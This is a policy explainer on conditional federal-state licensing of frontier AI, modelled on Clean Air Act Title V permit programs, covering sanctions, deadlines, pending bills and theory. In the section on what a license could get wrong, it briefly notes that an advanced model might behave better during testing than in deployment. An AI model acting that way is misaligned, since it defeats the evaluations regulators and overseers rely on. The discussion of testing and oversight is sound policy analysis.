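# Conditional federal-state licensing of frontier AI: designs and enforcement

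## What a conditional federal-state license is

A conditional federal-state license is permission that a US state grants a company under a state program that the federal government has approved and can take over. The federal government writes the standard, and each state issues licenses for as long as its program meets that standard. Congress has set up roughly similar arrangements for air pollution, nuclear materials and parts of finance, but never for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

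The scheme might affect a frontier developer, a company that trains such models, as follows. A state passes a licensing law, a federal agency approves the state's program, and in January 2028 the state licenses a developer to release a new model. A year later, federal reviewers examine the state's files and find that its office has two technical staff, who have read almost none of the safety reports they collected. On March 1, 2029, the agency sends the state a formal notice of the failure. The state has 18 months to fix the problem and does little. On September 1, 2030, the agency starts withholding federal grants from the state. On March 1, 2031, it takes over the program, and the developer, which has broken no rules, now deals with federal officials.

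The story is hypothetical, but its deadlines come from the federal Clean Air Act. Under the act's permit provisions, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, sanctions on the state become mandatory 18 months after the notice, and the federal government must step in after two years. By March 2031 the model in the story would be more than three years old, which shows why deadlines matter so much for AI.

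### The terms

Laws and bills mostly define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) introduced in the U.S. House in July, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois use the same figure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

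Computing is an imperfect stand-in for capability. The House bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so a dangerous model below the threshold would stay outside the law until Congress acted. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency instead decides which models count, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

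A license is government permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, nobody may operate a major source of pollution except in compliance with a permit. Registration, disclosure and audit are weaker duties because none of them requires a company to get an official's approval before it goes ahead. A company registers by identifying itself to the government, discloses by publishing information, and undergoes an audit when an outsider checks its conduct.

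The FRONTIER Act includes all of these duties, but it would not license developers. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer that skipped any of this would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, but it would still not need anyone's consent to train or release its next model. The bill would instead license the assessors, private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the largest developers would have to retain.

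The bill's emergency orders also fall short of a license. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas licensing usually puts that burden on the applicant. A delay in issuing an emergency order would also leave the model in use, while a delay in issuing a license keeps it off the market.

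An approved state program consists of a state's licensing law and the staff and procedures behind it, which a federal agency has accepted together as meeting the federal standard. For air permits, the U.S. Code requires the state to have adequate personnel and funding, and the legal authority to revoke permits and fine violators.

Under interim approval, the agency accepts, for a limited time, a program that meets most of the requirements, and tells the state what it must still change. In the air statute, this approval lasts two years at most and the agency cannot renew it. The threat of sanctions and takeover is suspended until the approval expires. Without the bar on renewal, a state could keep getting extensions and never make the remaining changes.

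A deficiency notice is a formal federal finding that a state is running its approved program badly, and it starts the period the state has to fix it. A state can receive one even if its law hasn't changed, for example if it has stopped inspecting or lost its engineers to better-paid jobs.

Federal takeover means the federal agency runs all or part of the program in place of the state. Under the air statute, the state's program remains valid until the federal one takes effect. A similar rule for AI would prevent a gap in which no agency could license developers.

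### Two sets of sanctions

A conditional scheme penalizes two parties for two different failures, and people debating "enforcement" often conflate the two. Sanctions on a state pressure it to fix its program. The usual example is withholding federal funds, with federal takeover as the fallback. Under the air statute, the agency may impose sanctions at any time after a deficiency notice and must impose them at 18 months if the state has not fixed the problem.

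Developers face sanctions if they breach their license or operate without one. The sanctions escalate from correction orders and fines to suspension or loss of the license. The state ordinarily imposes them because it issued the license. For air permits, a state must have the power to fine violators up to at least $10,000 a day for each violation.

Either set can apply without the other. If a developer breaks its license terms in a well-run state, the developer is penalized and the state loses nothing. A state that never inspects anyone can lose its grants even if every developer complied. The hard case is a developer that breaks the terms in a state that doesn't enforce them. The federal agency then has a claim against both, and it need not wait two years to act against the company, because the air statute preserves its power to enforce state-issued permits.

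Two AI measures show why the difference matters. The FRONTIER Act's $1 million daily penalty falls on developers, so it would do nothing about a state office that never did its job. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A conditional licensing scheme also relies on withholding money, but it would penalize a state for licensing badly rather than for regulating too much.

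### Floor, ceiling, condition

Preemption is federal law displacing state law. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private actors there (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). Congress therefore cannot remove state AI laws without putting federal regulation in their place. It has three main ways to fit its own rules to those of the states.

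A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules. For example, Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on November 19, 2026, would preserve state laws more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

A federal ceiling displaces stronger rules too. The July version of the same bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, however protective those obligations were. In June, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that an earlier draft by the same two sponsors would turn the existing floor into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, 2026).

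Under a condition, state law governs for as long as federal approval lasts. With air permits, for example, the federal agency stops issuing permits in a state once it approves the state's program, and must eventually resume issuing them if the program fails. A condition determines who runs the program. It doesn't determine how strict a state may be, as floors and ceilings do, so a conditional license for AI would still need a rule on whether a state could add tougher terms. A floor alone also leaves open who decides whether a state's law is good enough. Under a conditional license, the federal agency would decide that before the state issued its first license.

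The US Constitution forbids Congress from ordering states to make or enforce law, which is called commandeering. A conditional scheme therefore has to leave each state free to decline, even if declining costs it money or brings in a federal program.

### The legal position in December 2026

Nobody in the United States needs a license to train or release a frontier model. A section of Executive Order 14409, of June 2, invites developers to let the government examine their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. In September the heads of six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

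Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October opinion piece that called for licensing, slightly overstates the case in arguing that the country has no legal authority to halt frontier AI before it becomes dangerous. On June 12, the AI company Anthropic disabled two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government ordered it to suspend access for all non-US nationals. The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the most likely legal basis is an export-control statute that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export license. The department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

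So the federal government can take a model offline at short notice, at least when it can frame the problem as foreign access. But this was a one-off order to one company, with no published standard that other developers could meet, and the states had no part in it.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require a license. They rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and the Illinois law adds audits. The Illinois law was awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared the three in June, but by July Trahan's office listed it as a statute.

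Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law when Anthropic began circulating its own draft bill in October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Several bills besides the FRONTIER Act are pending. Of these, the closest to a license is Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and model reviews in place. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the result as a permit system under a new federal department, which would make it a purely federal license.

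When the new Congress takes office in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump remains president, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). AP reported that, as of December 4, lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal AI rules should preempt state ones.

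Much of the public argument is between a single national standard and a federal floor. At a Washington panel on December 1, the head of a technology trade group wanted one standard for all 50 states, while a privacy advocate wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objected to a proposed three-year bar on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The same objection would apply to a conditional license that took two years to deal with a failing state.

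### Why the evidence is indirect

No conditional license for frontier AI exists, so nobody can measure how well one works. The evidence has to come from comparable fields. Fu and Phillips-Robins took this approach when they drew on aviation, food labels, car emissions and nuclear power to ask when Congress should preempt state AI law. Their analysis also suggests a limit to such comparisons. A factory stands in one state and pollutes the air around it, whereas they describe model development as closer to a single national market with large economies of scale, which strengthens the case for federal rules. Air permits may therefore show a good deal about how federal agencies treat weak state programs, but much less about which state should license a developer whose model people use in all fifty.

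There are seven kinds of indirect evidence. Theory offers reasons for and against dividing a license between two levels of government. Statutes in other fields provide working designs, and court rulings establish how much pressure Congress may put on a state or a developer. Histories of federal takeovers show whether agencies carried out their threats, while program records and statistical studies provide evidence on whether state programs perform better or worse under federal supervision. The last two kinds concern AI itself. The state laws now in operation test whether a state can supervise a frontier developer at all, and the federal bills show how close Congress has come to writing a conditional license.

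## Theory: why split a license between two levels of government

Splitting a license between the federal government and the states is worth designing only if frontier AI should need a license at all. Most of the arguments for requiring one were made in 2023 and 2024, nearly all by people who had a single national regulator in mind. The reasons for involving the states come from the theory of federalism, and the theory of enforcement helps explain when a split would be stable.

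### The case for a license

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts from three features of the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can emerge without the developer expecting or noticing them. Once a model is widely released, its developer can't reliably stop people from misusing it. Models also spread quickly, through theft and leaks as well as deliberate release. A license might prevent harm, whereas a fine is imposed only after the harm has occurred.

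They considered licensing both the release of a model and its development. A release license would resemble drug approval, but it might come too late, because thieves can steal a model before launch and companies often use new models internally first. Regulators in other fields already step in earlier. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights, and most people who hold the riskiest pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

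Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate, and they worried that it would overburden the developers of 2023's models. After the classified hacking tests and the Anthropic shutdown of June 2026, the first condition looks much closer to being met than it did in 2023, but people still disagree about whether other rules are inadequate.

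That disagreement is partly about how far to trust the companies. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him after a power struggle in which most of the board lost their seats. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, cited the episode as a sign of the limits of self-regulation and called for considering licenses throughout a model's life cycle.

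*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a procedure based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. A developer planning a training run above a computing threshold would first apply for a training authorization, with details of the model, a timeline and an estimate of how its capabilities would grow. The regulator would monitor the training, and during it the two sides would draw up a plan in which the regulator listed the requirements for release and the developer proposed experiments to show that the model met each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating the conditions of lawful release and the safeguards that had to stay in place afterward.

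Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain what requiring permission adds to requiring tests. Under what they call approval regulation, a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. Frontier developers, which depend on regularly releasing new models, would presumably feel the same pressure.

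The idea reached Congress in September 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) and Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) released their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. An independent federal oversight body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that they ran programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The framework also suggested considering whether state attorneys general should share the power to enforce, but states would not have issued licenses themselves.

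Two years later the same senators introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). The Energy Department would use the results to help design a permanent evaluation framework (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

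### What a license could get wrong

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), warned in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* in January 2024 that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. In a later paper, he and Ezell explained the mismatch. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have decades of statistics on how often and how badly. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Developers instead rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behavior, but testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Similarly, the stress tests that banks ran before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also behave better during testing than in use.

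It is also unclear what the regulator is approving. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a company can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and either change may alter the risk. Carpenter and Ezell stress that these problems don't prove licensing is impossible, since tests and institutions can improve.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that regulators could start before the tests are ready by holding developers to broad principles under close supervision, then write more specific rules as they learn. That seems sensible for a single regulator but awkward for a split license. A federal agency can easily tell whether a state made a developer run a particular test, but if the standard requires only that models be safe, almost any state can claim that its program meets it, and the agency will have trouble defending a deficiency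 notice.

In July the Cato Institute (2026) complained that officials had evaluated and held back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato took this as evidence against vetting, but it is at least as good an argument for a statute that requires the regulator to publish its standard.

Licensing may also protect dominant companies, because a large developer can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a newcomer. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller firms for this reason. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best with few firms, because a regulator can keep track of them. If so, licensing might entrench the concentration that helps make frontier AI practical to license.

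Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a related danger. An agency that lacks experts has to rely on companies' accounts of their models. Anderljung and colleagues list defenses such as independent experts and a waiting period before officials can take industry jobs. A second level of government could help, since a company would have to win over two regulators. But it could also increase the risk if the first regulator is a small state office that depends on one or two developers for expertise.

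The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) instead favors more funding for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models in partnership with developers. The paper notes that most major developers already take part in voluntary testing. Such partnerships may well give officials most of the information a license would, but they don't let officials stop a release. The paper itself says the more important question is what happens after the government gets access.

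Even a mature licensing agency can fail to enforce its conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, often on the condition that companies carry out further research. Five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments. If an AI license came with conditions, someone would have to check them for years after the model's release.

### Which government should issue it

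The usual argument for central government is that harm crosses borders. Suppose a safety review would cost a state 20 in lost business and prevent 100 of expected harm, spread evenly over the country's population. A state with a tenth of the population would avoid only 10 of that harm, so it would skip the review, even though the country would gain 80 overall. A state with no developers might make the opposite mistake and demand overly expensive safeguards, because other states would lose the business. Frontier AI fits this pattern unusually well, since a model licensed in one state can do damage in all of them.

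The legal scholar Kevin Frazier would leave frontier models to Congress. In testimony to a House subcommittee (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025), he argued that threats such as AI-assisted bioweapons are matters of national security and so belong exclusively to the national government. He also argued that pork is still pork when California sets conditions for the pigs whose meat can be sold there, but a model trained to satisfy one state will differ from a model trained to satisfy another. No developer can afford 50 training runs, each of which may last months, so one influential state would shape the model that everybody gets, including people who have no vote there. Frazier would let states regulate how people use AI locally, for example through rules on deceptive practices and government purchasing.

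This argument is strong against 50 different training standards but much weaker against state offices that all apply one federal standard, because a developer could meet that standard with a single training run. The offices might still interpret the standard differently, and somebody would have to decide which state licenses which developer. Frazier's point about voters also loses some force if Congress, which represents everyone, writes the standard.

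In *Federalism & Algorithms*, the law professor David Rubenstein (2025) starts from congressional inaction, noting that the 118th Congress (2023–2024) considered dozens of AI bills but passed none regulating AI in the private market. Frazier holds that federal silence on a national issue doesn't invite states to step in. Rubenstein replies, in effect, that state law stands unless federal law displaces it. He adds that the industry is partly responsible for the patchwork of state laws because it lobbied against national rules.

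States can also try several approaches at once and learn faster than a single national regulator would. Even a failed bill may be informative. For example, companies that had told Congress they supported oversight opposed California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Rubenstein also values redundancy, because if one level of government gives in to industry or does nothing, the other can still enforce the law.

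He concedes that differing state rules burden companies, particularly small ones, and that states without technical experts may leave their residents exposed. Two of his arguments apply less well to a frontier license than to AI law in general. States could learn a lot from one another about AI in hiring, where thousands of employers use it, but each state would see very few frontier license cases because there are only a handful of developers. And if every state must apply the same federal standard, states can experiment only with how they review a model.

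The backstop argument has a different problem. If the federal government doesn't act, the federal agency approves no state programs, and the states can't step in. Congress could avoid this by letting state licensing laws operate until the agency has ruled on them, but developers would face differing state rules in the meantime.

Rubenstein discusses arrangements close to a conditional license, such as conditional preemption, in which a state keeps its own law only by joining a federal program. Congress can also offer money to states that join. He suggests that Congress could let federal and state governments enforce the same AI statute, fund states' AI safety testing, or give grants only to states that adopt the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk-management framework. He thinks a large cooperative scheme is unlikely any time soon but smaller ones are readily achievable.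 If a large one does emerge, he expects friction over state laws to be the cause.

Rubenstein doesn't expect the federal and state partners to get along. A federal agency that relies on states to do the work can't watch everything they do, and a state may delay or resist from inside the program. He draws on Jessica Bulman-Pozen and Heather Gerken, who call this "uncooperative federalism" and see some good in it, since a state's resistance can expose a bad federal rule. The federal side may also play favorites, overlooking violations by states that support the administration and bargaining hard with the rest when they need a waiver. A governor deciding whether to fix a weak licensing office would therefore have to consider both what the statute requires and how the administration is likely to treat the state.

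### Why sanctions escalate

Whoever supervises a state or a developer needs sanctions severe enough to deter violations but mild enough that they can be used. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the classic answer, an enforcement pyramid, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). At the base, the regulator relies on persuasion, and most cases end there. If a firm resists, the regulator escalates to warning letters, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the license. It moves back down when the firm cooperates.

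A regulator whose only sanction is closing a company is weak, because everyone knows it won't do that over a late report. Intermediate sanctions give it a next step it would plausibly take. The power to close a company still matters, since a firm is more willing to listen to a polite request if it knows that repeated refusal can lead to closure. Anderljung and colleagues sketched a similar range of sanctions for frontier developers, from publicly naming violators through fines to revoking a license. For a state, the sanctions would range from a deficiency notice to a federal takeover.

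An example with invented numbers shows what those steps have to achieve. A state saves 10 by running a weak program and would lose 30 if the federal agency sanctioned it. If the state puts the probability of a sanction at *p*, its expected loss is 30*p*, and it complies only if that is more than 10, so *p* has to be above one third. This probability is the chance that the agency notices the problem multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If federal reviewers catch half of all weak programs, the agency must sanction more than two thirds of the ones they catch.

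The agency's threats are credible only if carrying them out would leave it better off. Suppose that in a takeover the agency would gain 40 from better licensing but lose 50, mostly from hiring staff and fighting the state's politicians. It would end up 10 worse off, so the state can ignore the threat. If the agency instead withheld a grant, it would gain 15 and lose 5, leaving it 10 better off, so that threat is credible.

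A credible threat can still be too small to change the state's behavior. If the state gains 10 from its weak program and would lose only 8 by losing the grant, it will keep the program even when it is certain of the penalty. The agency needs a sanction that greatly hurts the state but does little harm to the agency's own interests.

Congress or the agency could make the takeover threat credible too:

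- **Other states may be watching.** If one takeover frightened two more states into fixing their programs, and each repair was worth 6 to the agency, the total gain would be 52 against a cost of 50.
- **A binding deadline makes inaction costly.** If missing the deadline would cost the agency 15 in lawsuits and angry hearings, it would rather lose 10 on a takeover.
- **A standing federal staff makes a takeover cheaper.** If the agency already employed people who could review models, the cost might fall from 50 to 35, which is less than the gain of 40.

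A state can gain by delaying repairs to a weak program. Suppose it saves 10 units for each year the program stays weak. If sanctions become mandatory after 18 months, as under the Clean Air Act, it can save up to 15 units before then. If it repairs the program just before the deadline, it keeps nearly all of those savings and pays no penalty. A state that reasons this way will expect no penalty for waiting out the grace period, unless the agency uses its power to impose sanctions earlier.

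A developer may likewise doubt that any regulator would suspend a model that hospitals and banks have built into their systems, because doing so might cause too much damage. Regulators would then have to rely mainly on fines and limits on particular uses.

The example assumes that states weigh losses fairly dispassionately. Some governors would gain votes by defying Washington, which would reduce the loss below 30 and raise the required probability of a sanction. If defiance were worth 10 to a governor, the net loss would be 20 and the agency would have to sanction more than half the time.

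### Private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would give most of the work of governing frontier AI to private bodies. Ball worries less about AI companies capturing a central regulator than about other groups doing so. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and other professionals threatened by AI could press the regulator to slow the technology down, for instance by requiring a licensed human to check an AI system's work. He also argues that overseeing AI will require AI, which governments are slow to adopt, and that Congress underfunds even popular agencies, such as the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Most of these objections would apply at least as strongly to a small state office.

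Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several competing private regulators. A developer could volunteer for certification by one of them, which would set technical standards and audit the developer every year. In return, the developer would be protected from tort suits for damages caused by other people misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball thinks courts are a poor place to set AI standards, and he notes that a phone company isn't liable when a swindler uses its lines.

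If certifiers compete, developers will choose the most lenient one. Under Ball's harsh remedy, if the commission finds a certifier negligent and revokes its license, all of the certifier's clients lose their liability shield, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer would then have good reason to avoid a lax certifier.

That works only if developers believe the commission would revoke a license. Revocation would expose blameless companies, perhaps including some of the country's largest, to lawsuits, so it looks more like the takeover that costs 50 than the grant that costs 5. Ball calls revocation blunt and intends it for serious misconduct. The commission would also audit and relicense certifiers periodically, but his outline gives it little else to use against a mediocre one.

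Ball's plan is voluntary, so it isn't a license in the strict sense. A developer can stay out and face the lawsuits instead, and Ball welcomes this as a market test of whether his system beats existing law. The incentive to join may be weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has, and beyond some point protection from further claims is worth little to it. Ball allows for a version in which the protection weakens or disappears above a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage.

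Either Congress or a state could adopt the plan, and certifiers would work across state lines, so developers would not need a separate review in each state. The FRONTIER Act's system of independent verification organizations is similar but compulsory. A conditional license could also use private certifiers. States would then need to hire fewer experts, but the federal agency would have to judge how well each state supervised its certifiers.

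With or without certifiers, the outcome depends on how often governments carry out their threats, which theory can't determine. In the example, a state complies if it expects a sanction more than one time in three. Finding out whether real agencies act that often, or closer to one time in fifty, requires the records of existing programs.

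## The fullest statutory model: state air permits

Title V of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990, sets dates on which penalties become mandatory, so a state with a weak licensing office has to guess less about how likely it is to be penalized. Title V also has the other parts of a conditional license, with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the federal role.

### What the permit does

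Title V applies to large stationary sources of air pollution, such as refineries and power plants, and to some smaller ones. Other parts of the Clean Air Act limit what a plant may emit, and the Title V permit collects those limits in one document. In *Guidance on Streamlining Clean Air Act Title V Operating Permit Renewals*, the EPA's air chief, Szabo (2026), reminded regional staff that a permit is not supposed to create new substantive duties.

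A state permit writer therefore mostly works out which existing limits apply to a plant and how the plant will prove it meets them. This also makes the EPA's job easier, because it can check a permit against published federal rules and spot any the permit leaves out.

The permit holder must submit monitoring results at least every six months and certify its compliance at least once a year. In return, under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, a plant that follows its permit has met its duty under Title V, and the permit can extend that protection to other air rules it covers. Title V sets minimum requirements, and states may add their own permitting requirements if these are consistent with the act.

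### Getting a program approved

Congress gave the EPA 12 months to write rules for state programs and gave governors three years to submit a program. The EPA published its rules on July 21, 1992, eight months late, which left the states less than 16 months to respond instead of 24.

*State program submittals and transition*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online compilation of federal rules, requires a governor to submit a copy of the state's law and a legal opinion, usually from the state's attorney general, that the state has the necessary powers. The state must also list the number and occupations of its staff, estimate its costs for the first four years and explain how it will pay them. The EPA can therefore judge whether a state office can do the work before that office issues any permits.

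The EPA has 60 days to check that a state's submission is complete and one year from receipt to approve or disapprove it. If the state materially changes its submission during that year, the EPA can take up to a year from receiving the new version. If the EPA disapproves a program, it must list the changes needed, and the governor has 180 days to resubmit.

The table shows the original calendar for a state that filed on the last permitted day, assuming the EPA used its full year to decide.

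| Date | What was due | How the law counts it |
|---|---|---|
| November 15, 1990 | Title V becomes law | Starting point |
| November 15, 1991 | EPA rules for state programs | 12 months after enactment |
| November 15, 1993 | The state's program | 3 years after enactment |
| January 14, 1994 | EPA check for completeness | 60 days after receipt |
| November 15, 1994 | EPA approval, interim approval or disapproval | 1 year after receipt |
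| May 14, 1995 | New submission from a disapproved state | 180 days after notification |
| May 15, 1995 | Mandatory sanctions on a state that submitted nothing | 18 months after the program was due |
| November 15, 1995 | Federal program in a state with neither full nor interim approval | 2 years after the program was due |
| May 15, 1996 | Mandatory sanctions on a disapproved state | 18 months after disapproval |
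| May 15, 1996 | Corrections from a state with interim approval | 6 months before that approval expires |
| November 15, 1996 | Last possible day of interim approval | 2 years after the EPA grants it |

The takeover deadline runs from the day the program was due, but a disapproved state's sanctions deadline runs from the disapproval. If a state filed on time and the EPA disapproved its program a year later, the state would face a federal program six months before sanctions became mandatory, though the EPA could impose them earlier.

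The EPA also missed the takeover date. It published the rules for running its own permit program, *Federal Operating Permits Program* (1996), on July 1, 1996, more than seven months after the first federal programs were due. Those rules set July 31, 1996 as the earliest date for a federal program in a state that lacked approval. Until the rules were published, a state could reasonably doubt that the EPA would take over, because the agency had no finished procedure for doing so.

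### Interim approval

The EPA's rules set 11 minimum tests for interim approval. For example, the state must already collect adequate fees, be able to penalize violators, let the public comment, and refuse to issue any permit the EPA objects to. A program can pass with gaps, but not in the core powers of a licensing office.

The state must submit its corrections at least six months before the interim approval expires. If the EPA hasn't fully approved the program by the expiry date, a federal program takes effect that day.

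Plants are largely protected from all this. When the EPA proposed interim approval for part of Texas's program in 1995, it explained that permits issued under such a program would have full standing. The permits also last for their full term, so a plant keeps its permit until then even if the state fails to finish its program.

The statute's bar on renewal was weaker in practice than it looks. The Code of Federal Regulations (2004) lists Alabama's interim approval as running from December 15, 1995 to December 1, 2001, almost six years, although the statute allows only two.

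### Sanctions on a state

Title V borrows its sanctions from the act's provisions on state plans for cleaning up polluted areas. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code provides two of them, stricter offset requirements and a freeze on highway money.

Offsets are cuts in existing pollution that a company must arrange before it can build a new source in an area that fails a federal air standard. In the cleaner of these areas, each new ton of smog-forming pollution ordinarily requires about 1.1 tons of cuts, so a factory that would emit 100 tons a year would need about 110 tons of cuts. The sanction raises the ratio to at least 2 to 1, so the same factory would need at least 200 tons.

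The highway sanction stops the federal government from approving most road projects and grants in the affected area. Safety projects can go ahead, as can public transit, bus lanes and other projects that reduce pollution from traffic.

According to the eCFR's *Selection of sequence of mandatory sanctions*, the offset sanction normally applies at 18 months and the highway sanction six months later. The EPA can reverse the order by regulation. If it finds that the state has acted in bad faith, both apply at 18 months. The act also lets the EPA withhold grants for state air programs, although Title V specifically mentions only the offset and highway sanctions.

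The offset sanction punishes a state indirectly, by making building more expensive for companies that may have done nothing wrong rather than by taking money from the state's treasury. Congress presumably counted on those companies to complain to the governor. The highway sanction affects the state more directly, and contractors and commuters will complain about that too.

Both sanctions also apply only in areas that fail a federal air standard. A state with clean air everywhere could run its permit office very badly without losing highway money or facing a stricter offset ratio. The main threat to such a state is a federal takeover.

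Sanctions can take effect on the statutory deadlines. Guam, for example, failed to submit parts of a sulfur dioxide plan, a duty separate from running a permit program but subject to the same sanctions. EPA's *Sanctions Clocks Under the Clean Air Act as of April 14, 2023* (2023) dates the finding of this failure to December 3, 2020, the offset sanction to June 3, 2022 and the highway sanction to December 3, 2022. Both sanctions were still in force in April 2023.

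Before the EPA has finished checking a state's fixes, the rules for those plans also let it make a provisional finding that the state has corrected the problem. This finding postpones a coming sanction or suspends one already in force. If the EPA later reverses it, a suspended sanction returns immediately, and only a final finding ends the matter. This seems a sensible compromise, since a state that has corrected the problem shouldn't keep losing money while federal officials finish their review.

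### Deficiency notices

The EPA can withdraw a state's approval if the state repeatedly issues defective permits, acts too slowly on applications or fails to collect fines. It can also do so if the state's legislature or courts weaken the state's powers. In its *Notice of Deficiency for Clean Air Act Operating Permits Program*, the EPA objected to a Kentucky law that gave companies privileges and immunities for their internal environmental audits. The EPA found that the law unduly restricted the state's ability to impose penalties and give the public access to information.

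The program stays in effect after the notice, and the state keeps issuing permits. The statute lets the EPA impose sanctions at any time from then on, but the agency's rules first give the state 90 days to take "significant action." The following table applies the rules to a notice issued on March 1, 2027 to a state with polluted areas.

| Date | What happens | Time since notice |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | EPA notifies the state and publishes its reasons | Start |
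| May 30, 2027 | If the state has taken no significant action, EPA may withdraw approval, impose sanctions or start a federal program | 90 days |
| August 28, 2027 | Normal deadline for the state to revise its program | 180 days |
| September 1, 2028 | If the problem remains, EPA must impose the first sanction, normally 2-to-1 offsets | 18 months |
| March 1, 2029 | The second sanction applies, and EPA must run a federal program | 2 years |

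A state that shows it needs new legal powers can have two years to revise its program, but sanctions become mandatory after 18 months, so a state that takes the full two years will spend the last six months under sanctions. Read literally, the takeover provision lets a state prevent a federal program only if it corrects the problem within 18 months, so a repair in month 20 would come too late.

The biggest weakness of these deadlines is that they start only when the EPA determines that a state is running its program badly, and Title V sets no date by which the EPA must make that determination. Congress left that finding to the agency but made action nearly automatic afterward, which may discourage findings. An agency that lacks the resources to take over a state's program has a reason to avoid issuing a notice that would commit it to doing so.

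The EPA looks for problems partly through periodic reviews of state programs. In its third review of Alaska's permit program, *ADEC Title V Program Review* (2026), the agency judged the program strong and the staff technically proficient. It had sent its opening letter and request for information in January 2025, and Alaska revised its permit data in February 2026. A review that takes more than a year is probably fast enough for plants with five-year permits.

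### How a takeover works

The eCFR's *Program implementation* section lets the EPA take over all or part of a state's program, even when the state's deficiencies are limited. The EPA can also set up a federal program and delegate some of the work back to the state, though delegation doesn't count as approval of the state's own program.

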